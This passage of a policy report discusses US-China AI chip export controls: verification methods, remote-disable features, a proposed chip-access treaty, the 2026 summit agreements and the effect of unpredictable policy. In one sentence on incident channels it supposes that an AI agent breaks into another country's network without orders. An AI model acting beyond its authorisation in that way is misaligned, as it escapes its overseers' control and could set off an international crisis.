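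Checking how someone uses a chip is harder. Software can recognise AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic, and in one set of tests it was right 95 per cent of the time. But Ansari found no systematic tests against users trying to disguise their work. Even 95 per cent may not be good enough for a treaty. If 10 out of 1,000 computing jobs broke the rules, a check with that accuracy would flag about 60 jobs, about 50 of them wrongly. Each false alarm could start a dispute between governments that already distrust each other.

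Chip designers could instead build in a secure meter that counts operations. Nvidia's H100 already has counters, but engineers designed them for debugging, not to resist tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop a secure version, and another four years to get it into enough of the world's chips. If work had begun in April 2026, the meters would become widespread between late 2031 and 2034. China may be making its own advanced chips by then, and Huawei would not have to include a meter that American inspectors trust.

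Another idea is to limit the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Such groups could run a model and send text to users, but they could not efficiently join a large training run. The United States set a milder limit on connection speed in 2022, but DeepSeek still trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800 chips, which complied with that limit. A much tighter limit might work better, but it would still let China run many copies of a finished model, which matters for uses such as mass hacking.

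Inspections can replace some of this technology. Inspectors could already visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart think that governments could verify many AI agreements, even at short notice, if they had enough political will. Export restrictions make verification somewhat easier by keeping most advanced chips in a few countries, so that fewer governments have to take part.

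### Why might China distrust these features?

Some proposals go beyond tracking. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes "remote enforcement", in which a chip slows down or stops unless its digital certificate is regularly renewed. Exporting governments could use this to disable smuggled chips, but Chinese military planners would have to assume that the United States could also disable every such chip in China on the first day of a war. A state has the strongest motive to attack early when it expects a sudden loss of power, so the feature could make a crisis more dangerous even if nobody used it.

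Chinese officials have already raised this kind of suspicion. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

Tracking alone could also worry China, because a register of every advanced chip would give a list of targets to a government that wanted to sabotage its rival's projects, as MAIM describes. Satellites can already find the largest data centres, so the register would mainly expose the smaller ones.

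Designers could reduce these fears by making chips that report only their approximate location and have no off switch, and a neutral body could keep the register. Belfield also describes "multiparty control", in which the chips for a large training run start only after every party has approved it. That would treat both countries equally, but neither is likely to agree soon to let the other veto its most important AI projects.

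### Could the United States trade access for commitments?

Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty bars its members from exporting nuclear material to states that do not comply with international safeguards. Members of the chip agreement would export large numbers of advanced chips only to states that an international AI agency had found to be following agreed safety and security rules. With China, such a deal would need four steps:

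1. China declares its large data centres, and a register records the owner of every advanced chip.
2. Inspectors check a random sample. If a tenth of the chips in a data centre were missing, checking 30 would give about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one gap.
3. Exporters deliver new chips in instalments while inspectors find no breach.
4. If China breaks the rules, deliveries stop until it complies again.

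Instalments matter because delivered chips are hard to take back. If 600,000 arrived in one shipment, China could break the agreement the next day and keep them all. If 50,000 arrived each month and inspectors took three months to detect a breach, China would gain only 150,000. Belfield thinks losing future deliveries would be a serious penalty because chips go out of date within a few years. The penalty would also take effect gradually, leaving time to settle a dispute before either side felt desperate.

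Belfield expected the agency to begin with US allies and leave China out, because of mutual hostility, Chinese objections to the export controls and American fears of spying. Countries outside the agreement might resent it as an unfair division of the world, a criticism some already make of the nuclear treaty. Belfield answered that the agreement would give China a way to regain access to advanced chips, which the 2024 controls did not.

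The United States has since given up part of what it could have traded by allowing H200 sales to China without requiring any promise about AI from the Chinese government. The conditions on those sales bind the exporters and buyers.

### How much is access to chips worth in a negotiation?

Chatham House argues that chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint because smugglers evade the controls, companies such as DeepSeek get more out of fewer chips, and a country's success increasingly depends on how widely it uses AI. It proposes adding other controls, including limits on who can use frontier systems through the cloud, and coordinating them with allies. If it is right about chips, China has little reason to make large concessions to get them.

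Chinese companies want the chips, and some have paid up to twice the normal price for smuggled servers. But the Chinese government would have to make the deal, and it has been turning away licensed H200s. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" as China tries to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). To get much in return, American negotiators would probably have to offer Blackwell chips or chipmaking machines, which would also help China's armed forces more than H200s would.

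Trading away a security rule can also damage its credibility. After the US government gave up its H20 restriction as part of the 2025 deal on magnets, Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that other chip rules were negotiable. Dutch and Japanese officials, whose companies lose sales under similar restrictions, could ask whether the United States still believed the danger was real.

This objection is weaker if the United States gets security in return. Arms-control treaties limit one country's weapons in exchange for limits on another's, and such a trade doesn't imply that the weapons were harmless. A deal that traded chips for inspections of military AI would be easier to defend than one that traded chips for magnets or tariff cuts.

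Several American think tanks oppose even that kind of trade. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) wants the United States to reject any deal that eases chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends regular exchanges between technical experts, with export controls discussed separately, if at all. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, expects China not to negotiate in good faith on AI safety and argues that only narrow talks combined with maximum pressure through export controls can change its position.

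### What did the two governments agree on AI in 2026?

The first official AI talks between the United States and China, in Geneva in 2024, achieved little. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted.

The subject came up again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The Next Web reports that Trump confirmed both AI guardrails and H200 sales were on the agenda. China's foreign ministry said the two leaders had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. But they signed nothing on guardrails (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*).

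When Xi visited Washington in September, the United States and China set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

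An incident channel could help if, for example, an AI agent in one country broke into a network in the other without orders. A quick explanation might stop officials from treating an accident as an attack. But the fact sheet, as quoted, does not define an incident or name who would answer the call, and Wu says the Chinese statement gives few details.

Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The brief report does not list the guardrails. Trump said the two had discussed superintelligence but did not define it. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that the leaders also disagreed publicly about how to govern AI. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while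 Xi called for the technology to stay under human control.

The most specific commitment appears in Bessent's account of the meeting, carried by AsiaOne. He said the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The first promise would cover a drone that picks its own target, but the second might not. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the pledge will work. The pledge is broader but less precise than the November 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

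There is little sign that chip restrictions produced or prevented these agreements. Bessent said in May that the United States could discuss guardrails because China was "substantially behind us", as quoted in Newswav's *US and China discuss AI guardrails in Beijing talks*. This gives some support to the idea that the restrictions helped, and may explain why American officials were willing to talk, but it doesn't explain why Chinese officials were. The restrictions seem to have hindered talks in 2024, when the Chinese side wanted to discuss lifting them. In November 2026 the leaders made their pledge three days after the United States announced its remote-access rule, so new restrictions did not stop a vague agreement. New restrictions might still make a detailed agreement harder, because inspections require much more trust.

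The talks also face a practical obstacle that lifting every chip restriction would not remove. Neither government has an institution that combines technical testing of AI models with authority over national security, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026).

### Would more predictable rules help?

A rival reacts to the restrictions it expects as well as those it already faces. In the bargaining example based on Fearon's theory, a one-in-five risk of steep decline was just too low to give a state's leaders a motive to fight. If erratic policy led them to estimate the risk at one in four, they would have a motive, because peace would be worth at most about 3.93 to them, less than the 4 they could expect from war. The example assumes a much less destructive war than one between nuclear powers, but it shows how uncertainty alone can increase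 the danger.

American policy has been hard to predict since 2025. In less than a year, the government banned the H20, allowed it again and then permitted the far more powerful H200. In November 2026 it restricted remote access, which it had long allowed. Morrison Foerster says the controls have expanded "in fits and starts" since 2022. It also says the November rule contains contestable claims about the legality of earlier data-centre projects, so even companies that followed the old guidance may not know whether their projects were legal.

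It is also unclear who decides on restrictions. The Treasury helped write a rule that the Commerce Department issued, and Bessent has publicly differed with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions, though he later played down the disagreement. The president has loosened rules while Congress presses for tighter ones, which Chatham House calls "the worst of both worlds" because allies and suppliers cannot plan for either.

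These reversals give Chinese leaders a reason to wait, since the United States may lift restrictions again. They also give them a reason not to rely on American chips, since the United States may cut off a supply soon after allowing it. China's treatment of the H200 suggests that its officials have given more weight to the risk of a cutoff. If so, each reversal makes the next American offer less valuable to China.

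The US government could tell China what the restrictions will not cover by saying which chips and machines will stay on sale. It could also say how the limits will change as technology improves and what would lead it to tighten them, and explain new rules to Chinese officials in advance. The Bureau of Industry and Security presented the remote-access rule as bringing rented computing power into line with existing limits on shipments, while China's Ministry of Commerce said the rule went against what the two presidents had agreed. Putting the trade truce in writing would leave less room for such disputes.

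Predictability also makes evasion easier, however. Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to fit just inside published limits, and Chinese companies stockpiled foreign memory before the United States restricted it. Announcing a new restriction long in advance encourages more stockpiling. A promise to keep selling certain goods avoids this problem because it gives buyers less reason to hoard them. But a president's promise cannot bind Congress, and the Congress that takes office in January 2027 is likely to press for tighter rules.
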